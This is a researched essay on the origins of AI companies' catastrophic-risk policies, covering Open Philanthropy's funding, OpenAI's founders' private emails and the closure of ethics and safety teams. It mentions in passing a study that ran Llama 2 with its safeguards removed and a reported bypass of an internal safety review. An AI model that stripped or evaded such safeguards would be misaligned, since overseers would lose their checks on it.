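A fear of runaway AI does not lead directly to tests about viruses. The connection comes from a wider body of thought about how humanity might end. Its best-known ranking is in *The Precipice* (2020), by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford and one of the founders of effective altruism. Ord put his rough odds of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years as follows:

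| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord's estimates are personal judgements, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. He rates an engineered pandemic as about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity's prospects, and more than 300 times as likely as a natural pandemic.

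The reasoning is easier to assess than the numbers. A pathogen can do harm far beyond where it is released, unlike a bomb, because it replicates and travels with the people it infects. Natural diseases seldom combine very high lethality with very easy spread, but someone designing a pathogen could aim for both. As the techniques become cheaper, more people can try, and any one of them could start an outbreak.

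The focus on extinction also rests on the moral premise that future generations matter. If they do, killing everyone is far worse than killing nearly everyone, because it also prevents all the lives that might have followed. A remote chance of extinction can then take priority over a much more likely disaster that kills a million people. Someone who rejects this premise can still fear pandemics, but has less reason to prioritize them over harms that are already happening.

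Language models are relevant here because biological weapons take expertise to build. METR assumed that a person with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous one already, and that future models might supply that expertise to people who lacked it. AI would then worsen Ord's second-largest risk, besides being the largest itself. Open Philanthropy similarly grouped its AI and biosecurity programmes under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks", and it funded outside research on both subjects.

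The companies' policies don't follow Ord's list exactly. Chemical and radiological weapons can't spread between people, and it is hard to see how either could wipe out humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI still included them, under the label CBRN, which military and emergency planners used long before the AI companies adopted it. This suggests that security specialists influenced the vocabulary. Anthropic's decision to start with biology does match the existential-risk ranking, but a security official might have made the same choice for a practical reason. A nuclear weapon requires scarce material that a chatbot can't provide, whereas knowledge is a larger part of what a would-be bioterrorist lacks.

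### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Private writing should be a better guide to executives' sincerity than public statements, because sincere and cynical executives can sound alike in public. Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the organization's charitable mission, revealed an unusual amount of private material.

The verdict does not settle the question of motives because the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's claims, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury rejected the claims in May 2026 after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, and two hours of deliberation. It found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

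The documents contain real signs of fear. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes from a September 2017 call about OpenAI's legal structure, in which its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, suggested defining the mission as to "minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". That month Sutskever and Brockman also told Musk, then their largest donor, that his demands for control could let him become a dictator through AI. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. The two men had little reason to risk losing his funding if they only wanted a good story for the public, although they were also arguing about their own power in the company.

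Other messages show the founders treating their principles as an asset. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, because somebody unscrupulous might use its science to build an unsafe system. In the meantime, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." On the 2017 call, Musk thought it vital not to lose the "moral high ground", and a few months later Brockman called it "our biggest tool".

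In June 2015, Altman was also planning how to present a public letter on AI regulation. He suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way, then releasing the letter as though the work had led him to think about what constraints the world needed. This presentation was contrived, but OpenAI did not yet exist, so it had no documented harms to distract anyone from. The *OpenAI email archives* contain no proposal to talk about extinction in order to avoid liability.

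Brockman also wrote about money in his private journal, asking in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He explained in court that a billion dollars would make the effort worthwhile, Local News Matters reported. He testified that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Perhaps the most revealing passage is in the same email in which Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk about dictatorship. They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had expected good equity, so they had not pressed the question of who would control the technology. They took the danger seriously but, by their own account, money had made them attend to it less. They compared this with the attitude of AI experts who ignored safety because they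 did not really expect to succeed.

People trying to win a legal case selected all of this evidence. Musk's lawyers chose damaging lines, and OpenAI published longer extracts in response. Nearly all of the emails date from 2015 to 2019, so they can show that the fear came before the products, but not why OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework in 2023. Biological weapons do not come up in them.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This is one witness's account of one incident. If it is accurate, Altman, who in 2015 had wanted board consent for dangerous releases, was willing to get around a safety review once OpenAI had products to ship.

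### When belief and profit agree

Acting on their beliefs rarely required the founders to do anything unprofitable. Altman thought nobody could stop AI, so he started a laboratory. Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders and responded by building competing models. Both decisions follow from the premise that careful people should reach powerful AI before careless ones, and both made the founders very rich. The founders sincerely held this premise, but it could still have been a rationalisation.

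The computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the rewards for reaching AGI first might make safety "a secondary consideration". When a lawyer asked whether that would apply to Musk if Tesla was also developing AGI, Russell agreed that it would, Local News Matters reported. Even ARC Evals suggested that a developer might in some circumstances continue past its own limits if less careful competitors were racing ahead, provided it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, and openly admitted that its work was no longer safe.

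A related objection is that the safety staff are sincere but their employers may have commercial reasons for keeping them. Such people are often talented, they reassure officials, and their policies may make legislation look less urgent. *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?*, an overview on LessWrong, reports an objection from AI safety circles that these policies "serve to relieve regulatory pressure". METR responded to the complaint by revising its explanation of the policies a month after publication, to make clear that it did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. On this view, the staff's beliefs determined what the policies contained, but management decided whether to approve them based on commercial interest. That is more plausible for OpenAI, where the leaders' motives were more openly mixed, than for Anthropic, where the worried researchers were in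 charge, though they may have had mixed motives too.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a network whose members share moral convictions and ideas about what counts as knowledge. They find that the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Members bring the same assumptions to jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, which could explain their influence without a conspiracy or a central organiser.

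Anthropic's founders had known Christiano for years and already accepted most of his premises, so no funder had to order the company to adopt his idea for a scaling policy. Such ties are also a reason for caution about the apparent consensus, because twenty-one authors who have read the same books and attended the same workshops do not provide 21 independent opinions. Their shared background is no evidence that they are wrong, but it means outsiders have to examine the argument rather than count its supporters.

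The founders' beliefs explain the timing least well. Altman was writing about extinction in 2015, and a funder preoccupied with it had a seat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Yet in 2022 the company's published safety work still dealt mainly with spam, hate speech and malware. A fear that had existed for most of a decade cannot by itself explain a policy that appeared in December 2023. Something else must have changed, whether the models' abilities, the attention of governments, or the availability of a workable design for a rule.

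## Did the same funders pay for the evidence and the policy advice?

To a large extent, the same funders paid for both. By the autumn of 2023 Open Philanthropy, which had earlier held a seat on OpenAI's board, was funding fellows in Senate offices, two think tanks with influence in Washington, and several of the groups whose papers warned that open-weight models could help bioterrorists. It is less clear whether the money changed anyone's conclusions or affected the rules AI companies wrote for themselves.

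### Grants to think tanks

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon in Politico (October 2023), described this network. The largest recipient he named was Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, went on to the Biden White House and then to RAND, and Open Philanthropy began giving to RAND as well.

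| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Before its 2019 launch | $55 million | Starting the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a centre on China |
| RAND | Undated | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
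| RAND | From 2024 on | $16 million in four gifts | Mostly technology policy |

The gifts to RAND total $46 million. The undated gift, which Open Philanthropy assigned to its biosecurity programme, may be the grant that Politico put at $10 million in May 2023.

Matheny could spend all of these gifts to RAND at his discretion. In explaining the April 2023 gift, Open Philanthropy praised his earlier work at CSET, in the White House and at IARPA, a research agency for the intelligence services. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* names Luke Muehlhauser, then on Anthropic's board, as the person who recommended the October gift. Open Philanthropy already knew Matheny's priorities, so it had little need to tell him what to study.

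### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

In 2022 Open Philanthropy also started a fellowship to put people with technical knowledge into policy jobs. The first year cost $2,869,940 and supported 15 people, according to *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Two fellows went to the Senate, three to federal agencies and ten to think tanks. The consultants who ran the programme then set up a separate charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

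When Bordelon wrote, a Horizon fellow was handling AI or biosecurity for each of the three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets charities pay the fellows' salaries. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight nevertheless called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because the funder had ties to companies the fellows might help regulate.

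Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. He rejected the idea that money motivated the funders or the people they supported.

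The denial about screening needs some qualification. Open Philanthropy had advertised the original programme to people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. An August 2022 document found by Politico welcomed candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised "ideological diversity". Applicants didn't have to believe in an AI apocalypse, but the programme was bound to attract people who thought the subject was worth building a career on.

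The first fellows were a more mixed group than the critics implied. According to biographies published by Open Philanthropy, three of the 15 had worked at institutes devoted to existential or long-term risks. A fourth had researched algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in civic technology. A fifth had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that later briefed Congress on civil rights to offset the influence of Open Philanthropy's network. By 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

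The placements are documented, but claims about their effect on legislation are mostly guesswork. Young's office told Politico that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

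### RAND and the October 2023 order

RAND's influence is easier to trace. In April 2023, the month of the $5.5 million gift, RAND information scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network. The network is a group of policy organisations founded by the billionaire behind eBay. Alstott said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients of his email to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the document was not yet final. It also said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

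On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Earlier that month, Matheny had said at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action expected the following week.

Politico reported in December that RAND personnel, including its senior information scientist, had provided "substantial" written drafts for the order and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contained the testing rules. This summary of the report comes from Senator Ted Cruz's hostile letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. RAND's spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, which could be true even if his staff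 had written parts of it.

Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September. If RAND was already helping with the order by then, the testimony may have repeated the draft, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. His letter also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

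RAND helped to write the order while Open Philanthropy was funding RAND, but nobody has produced evidence that the funder asked for any of the order's provisions. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so officials there had reason to consult them regardless of who funded RAND's research.

### The hiring of Ben Buchanan and the Anthropic stake

Matheny's time in government became an issue again in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny used the same 1970 law to bring Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, into the White House to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced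 chips to China, which Anthropic later supported.

The documents establish the hiring, but they do not show that a donor directed Buchanan's work. Anthropic was just starting up when he joined the government in 2021, and its letter urging the Trump administration to keep the chip controls dates from 2025. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Chip controls also have little to do with biological-weapons thresholds, so even proof of a donor's influence on the controls would do little to explain why companies adopted those thresholds.

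Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It said in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the new name better reflected its work with many donors. That is plausible, since it began by advising essentially one couple, but the change also put some distance between its grants and a name that had come under attack in Washington.

The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer was consistent with his 2023 promise to put any returns into philanthropy. He no longer profits personally from the shares, but a charity that holds them still has more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

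### One experiment behind many citations

Critics of the network also questioned the research it paid for. In the essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn examined a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI which concluded that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn checked every citation in the paper about biological weapons and found no good evidence for the claim. AI researchers shared the essay on social media, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

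1a3orn applied two tests: whether a model provides any uplift, and whether a lack of information is what stops would-be attackers. If laboratory work and materials account for 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a perfect tutor removes at most 0.1% of it.

Several of the citations led back to a single experiment, in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic and got some alarming answers. No comparison group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment could not measure uplift. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, also cited the experiment, as did a statement from the think tank Helena. A follow-up by many of the same researchers used Llama 2, an open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, and again had no comparison group.

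1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and the company concluded that the added danger was probably small but growing fast. It published neither the data nor the basis for that judgement, so outsiders couldn't check it.

The essay then added up the funding. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the student experiment's authors worked, and $500,000 to Helena. It had also given $77,000 to another cited paper's author, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. These sums come to about $11 million, although 1a3orn put the total in the tens of millions. Much of this money was for general work, not for papers on bioterrorism.

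1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have funded honest research that happened to lack control groups, and policy writers then oversold it. Or Open Philanthropy might have wanted citations to support a ban on open models that it already favoured, and got them. 1a3orn allowed that the truth could be somewhere in between.

### What the researchers answered

A co-author of the Llama 2 study conceded the main point about method, saying the team had discussed a search-engine comparison beforehand and decided against it. The co-author agreed that a significant increase in risk from current open models "does not follow from the paper", but defended the warning about future ones. The co-author argued that a language model can act as a cheap expert tutor, and that anyone who expects such tutors to speed up drug research should expect them to help with weapons too. 1a3orn answered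 that a general biology tutor with safeguards would then be nearly as dangerous as one without them, since most useful questions sound innocent.

Other readers thought the essay had misread the policy paper. The paper says in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are already too risky, and it recommends that developers assess models before releasing them. 1a3orn accepted that the paper distinguished current from future models, but complained that its factual claims were about the distant future while its policy demands were about the present. One of the paper's co-authors called the criticism of the biological literature valid.

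A SecureBio employee, who disclosed the Open Philanthropy funding, argued that biosecurity researchers hold evidence they can't safely publish. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check whether that evidence is sound. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws passed based on private information should be especially open about the rest of their reasoning and should pay critics to test it.

The charge that Open Philanthropy paid for the conclusions it wanted held up worst. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* who had spent 18 months at an organisation it funded could recall only one project that had come from the funder, and suspected that researchers chose the topic because their peers found it exciting. Open Philanthropy had also funded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which produced a paper 1a3orn had cited arguing that knowledge was not the main obstacle to biological weapons.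 Another commenter pointed to research Open Philanthropy had funded that played down AI's contribution to the danger.

### Choosing the question without choosing the answer

A funder can change how a debate looks without corrupting anyone. Suppose 100 biologists have considered whether chatbots will help terrorists, and 20 of them are worried. If a foundation pays those 20 to write about it and nobody pays the other 80, every paper can be honest and the literature will still suggest that biologists broadly share the worry. Policymakers will also hear far more about chatbots and terrorism than about issues such as errors in automated welfare decisions, because no comparable donor is paying for work on those.

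The best test of whether Open Philanthropy also determined results is a RAND report from January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found that access to a language model made no statistically significant difference to the quality of simulated attack plans. The report thanks Matheny and Alstott. It attributes its funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" and RAND's own income but names no donor, so Open Philanthropy's money may or may not have paid for the study.

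RAND published an unwelcome result while Open Philanthropy was one of its donors, and it later received at least $8.5 million more, including the $6 million in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* and the $2.5 million in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. A member of the effective altruism forum who had helped to spread the earlier claims publicised the finding in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, to correct the record. The later gifts count against the idea that the funder paid only for alarming answers, but they are weak evidence because Mouton and colleagues had studied models from the summer of 2023 and still recommended watching future ones, as Open Philanthropy already wanted.

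Nor did the policy advice consistently favour the company in which Moskovitz had invested. Alstott and Matheny wanted licensing, and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that the burden would fall on large developers and spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". The executive who did call for it was Sam Altman of OpenAI, in which Open Philanthropy held no shares. (Altman had, however, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016.)

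The evidence above concerns influence on government. Open Philanthropy's documented links to OpenAI and Anthropic are board seats, investments and friendships. The claim that its research grants led those companies to adopt biological-weapons rules is an inference. The citations count against it, because the policy paper relied on Anthropic's unpublished tests, while Anthropic had its own experts and data.

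The dates don't support the inference much either. Anthropic published its first policy six weeks before Biden signed the order, so the order can't have prompted it, though staff may have seen such rules coming. OpenAI's framework appeared seven weeks after the order, late enough for RAND's drafting to have had some indirect effect, but no public document shows that it did.

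## Did companies replace responsible-AI staff with frontier-risk staff?

They mostly did not. From 2022 to 2024, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Google closed or broke up teams that worked on fairness, privacy and the social effects of AI. Around the same time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set up teams to study catastrophic risks. Only Google did both, and most of the people it moved went to the department that handles abuse of its products. In 2024 OpenAI also closed two teams that were preparing for far more powerful AI.

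| Date | Responsible-AI teams | Frontier-risk teams |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta closes Responsible Innovation (about 20 people) | |
| November 2022 | Twitter cuts its machine-learning ethics team (from 17 people to 1) | |
| March 2023 | Microsoft closes Ethics and Society (about 7 people, down from 30 in 2020) | |
| July 2023 | | OpenAI starts Superalignment, and Anthropic is building its Frontier Red Team |
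| October 2023 | | OpenAI announces Preparedness |
| November 2023 | Meta breaks up Responsible AI | |
| January 2024 | Google splits Responsible Innovation (about 30 people) | |
| February 2024 | | Google DeepMind forms its AI Safety and Alignment organisation |
| May 2024 | | OpenAI closes Superalignment |
| October 2024 | | OpenAI closes AGI Readiness |

The companies announced no headcounts when they launched the frontier-risk teams, so outsiders can't compare the totals. The right-hand column also makes the work look newer than it was. OpenAI and DeepMind had employed alignment researchers for years, and DeepMind built its 2024 organisation partly out of existing teams.

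### Where the ethics staff went

OpenAI started its Superalignment team ten months after Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team and four months after Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team. Those cuts did not make room for OpenAI's new teams, because they happened at other companies.

Microsoft's case is the best documented. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the company's Ethics and Society team employed engineers, designers and philosophers who helped product teams apply its AI principles. A reorganisation in October 2022 left the team with about seven people. In a recording obtained by Platformer, vice-president John Montgomery told them that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing staff very hard to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". He also promised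 that the team was not going away, but five months later the remaining staff learned on a video call that it was being eliminated.

Microsoft had by then invested $11 billion in OpenAI, so it had little need to save seven salaries. Montgomery's explanation is more believable. He said the company wanted product teams to do the work and wanted to release products quickly. Neither he nor the staff mentioned a new interest in pandemics or runaway AI.

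At Meta, generative AI products gained the most. The company closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, a year after a vice-president had publicly praised it (Taylor 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The team had examined possible harms to society from Facebook's products. Most of its members moved to other teams at Meta, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*.

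Meta's separate Responsible AI team lasted another year. In its submission to the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November 2023, Meta wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", and listed privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency as the team's subjects. Within weeks Meta had broken the team up. Most of its members went to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). A company spokesman said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across Meta. Meta didn't publish a frontier safety policy until 2025, more than a year after it broke up its central ethics team.

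Twitter dismissed nearly all of its ethics team without creating a frontier-risk team, even though its new owner, Elon Musk, had warned about existential risk for years and had helped to found OpenAI. Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed the ethics staff within about a week. Their team had run a public competition to find bias in Twitter's algorithms and had dealt with an image-cropping tool that seemed to favour white faces. AdExchanger (2023), citing CNBC, reported that one of the team's 17 members kept a job, although VentureBeat described the whole team as gone. Musk clearly ranked catastrophe above algorithmic bias, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But he also cut more than half of Twitter's staff, most of whom had nothing to do with ethics.

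### Google, where both things happened

Google is where we would most expect frontier-risk work to have displaced responsible-AI work, because it split its Responsible Innovation team a month before DeepMind announced its new safety organisation. The team reviewed projects against Google's AI principles. In 2023 it carried out more than 500 reviews, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Jen Gennai, who founded the team, stepped down as its leader in January 2024. Google kept 10% of the staff in place and moved the other 90% to trust and safety, which is part of the company's global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

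Trust and safety handles abuse of Google's products, so a reviewer who moves there can still work on present harms. Google apparently laid nobody off in the split. The remit of DeepMind's new organisation also went beyond catastrophe. Anca Dragan, who led it, listed bad medical advice, child safety and the amplification of bias as near-term concerns, alongside longer-term work on controlling very capable AI.

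In April 2024 Google moved other responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* says they moved "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". This put ethics staff and frontier-risk staff in the same organisation. The ethics staff may have lost some independence, but Google didn't replace them with specialists in biological weapons.

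The balance across the industry may still have shifted. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made OpenAI, and later Anthropic, much more influential. Neither is known to have closed an ethics team like Microsoft's, and Anthropic kept a societal impacts group led by Deep Ganguli, first author of its 2022 red-teaming study. But both companies gave catastrophic risk a higher priority than Meta or Twitter did. Their growth could therefore change what AI safety staff across the industry typically worked on, even if no company replaced one team with another.

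### Layoffs, transfers and the staff who stayed

*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since the start of 2022. The number of ethics jobs affected was in the dozens, a small fraction of the total, according to a Financial Times article that Creatori di Futuro reprinted as *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*. The article also reported cuts at Google, which wouldn't give a number, and at the Amazon-owned streaming service Twitch.

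Ethics teams seem to have been cut more deeply than the rest of their companies. Twitter lost more than half of its staff but about 94% of its ethics team. Microsoft laid off around 10,000 people, under 5% of its workforce, but closed its Ethics and Society team.

Percentages for such small teams can mislead, though, because companies often cut one whole team and leave another intact. In November 2022 Meta laid off 11,000 people, or 13% of its staff. VentureBeat reported that they included all 50 members of Probability, a machine-learning infrastructure group. Probability was larger than any ethics team in the table, and its work on chip design and recommendations was unlikely to hold up products on ethical grounds.

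The cuts also reached staff working on misinformation and abuse. AdExchanger listed cuts at Meta of 200 content moderators, more than 100 platform-integrity staff and 16 members of Instagram's well-being group, and at Google of a third of a department that worked against misinformation and radicalisation. Companies were spending less on several kinds of present harm at once, which suggests that they saw this work as a cost to reduce in a bad year. Responsible-AI teams would shrink under the diversion explanation, but they would also shrink under ordinary cost-cutting.

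Microsoft, Meta and Google all denied that they were giving up on responsible AI. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics. The Financial Times reported that they worked in that office, but Bove's account has them spread across the company. Microsoft didn't say how many did the work full time, so it is impossible to tell from that figure whether its effort grew or shrank.

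Moving ethicists into product groups can be reasonable, because a central team may find out about a product too late to change it. Meta (2022) reorganised its AI staff and moved Responsible AI into its Social Impact team. It admitted that centralisation had given it leverage in some areas but had made it hard to work closely with products. Twitch likewise made every team that built AI products responsible for bias.

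Staff at Microsoft saw a drawback to this. One former employee told Platformer that product teams would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The Ethics and Society team had worked with them to figure out how the principles applied. An ethicist inside a product group may also report to a manager who is trying to launch the product.

### Why ethics teams were easy to dissolve

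Ethics staff had little power even before the cuts. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops in 2022. They found that companies' official policies had little connection with their daily practice or results, which sociologists call decoupling.

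Interviewees rarely met open hostility. Colleagues agreed that fairness mattered but said there was no time to address it before the launch. A former engineer said no vice-president would defend an ethics team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, so ethics workers had to persuade them to pay for things like relabelling a dataset. One worker very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product.

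Measurement was also difficult. An intern had to show that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw strong enough evidence while he was there. When another worker recommended a fairness toolkit, engineers asked him whether the passing mark was 80% or 85%, and neither the law nor the research gave an answer.

Frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers whether their companies had a responsible-AI team. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team.

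Individuals had no formal power to stop a launch, so they had to decide whether to risk their careers by objecting. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to become a whistleblower without protection. The researchers thought these risks fell hardest on people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work.

This study is small and probably isn't representative. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. They didn't interview frontier-risk staff for comparison. Still, their account fits what happened at Microsoft. In 2022 the Ethics and Society team warned that Bing Image Creator could produce imitations of an artist's work that were almost impossible to tell from the original. It suggested blocking prompts that named living artists.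 Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking these prompts, although Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2023 policies gave frontier-risk staff formal power to stop a release, which the ethics workers lacked, even though Anthropic's first biological-weapons threshold had no number either. But the problems Ali and colleagues described predated those policies, so the new attention to catastrophe can't have caused them.

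### OpenAI's frontier-risk teams had trouble too

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment research, Jan Leike. The team was to spend four years looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then. This was an unusual promise for a safety team, because computing power is what a developer needs most for its products.

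OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% of its computing power. Leike joined Anthropic that May.

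Office politics may also have helped to end the team. Sutskever was one of the directors who briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. A team can also easily collapse after losing both its leaders. But the complaint about computing power concerned the months before Leike left, so the departures don't explain that complaint.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the wider world were prepared for very powerful AI. Miles Brundage, who led that work, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members elsewhere in the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he wanted to do research with fewer constraints.

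By the end of 2024, OpenAI had lost two teams that worked on longer-term problems but kept Preparedness, the team most closely tied to its releases. Preparedness tests models for the dangers listed in the company's Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to a research job on reasoning.

This weakens any claim that people who feared extinction had taken control of OpenAI. They could get a team and a large promise from the company, but they couldn't make it keep the promise. Anthropic, whose founders shared that fear, closed no comparable team in those years.

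The diversion explanation does a little better. It predicts that frontier-risk work will be mostly for show, and OpenAI's failure to deliver the computing power it promised Superalignment seems to fit that. But if OpenAI had run the team only to impress officials, it would have had good reason to keep it open, because closing it brought weeks of bad publicity. Competition between products explains more of the record, including Montgomery's instructions at Microsoft, Meta's transfers of staff to generative AI and Leike's complaint. It worked against long-term safety research as well as ethics work.

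### The teams in 2026

Ethics specialists have not regained their former position. Lisa Talia Moretti, a British academic who advises companies on AI, found in October 2024 that jobs in her field had "fallen off a cliff", according to The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025). She worked mainly with businesses adopting AI, so her experience is better evidence about the general market for ethicists than about the frontier developers.

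Frontier-risk staff have been leaving as well. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* reports that senior alignment and safety staff left OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI over the previous year, and that some hinted at disagreements over how fast to release models. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote on leaving that he had often seen how hard it was for people to act on their values. Resignations do not show that a team has shrunk, since companies can hire replacements.

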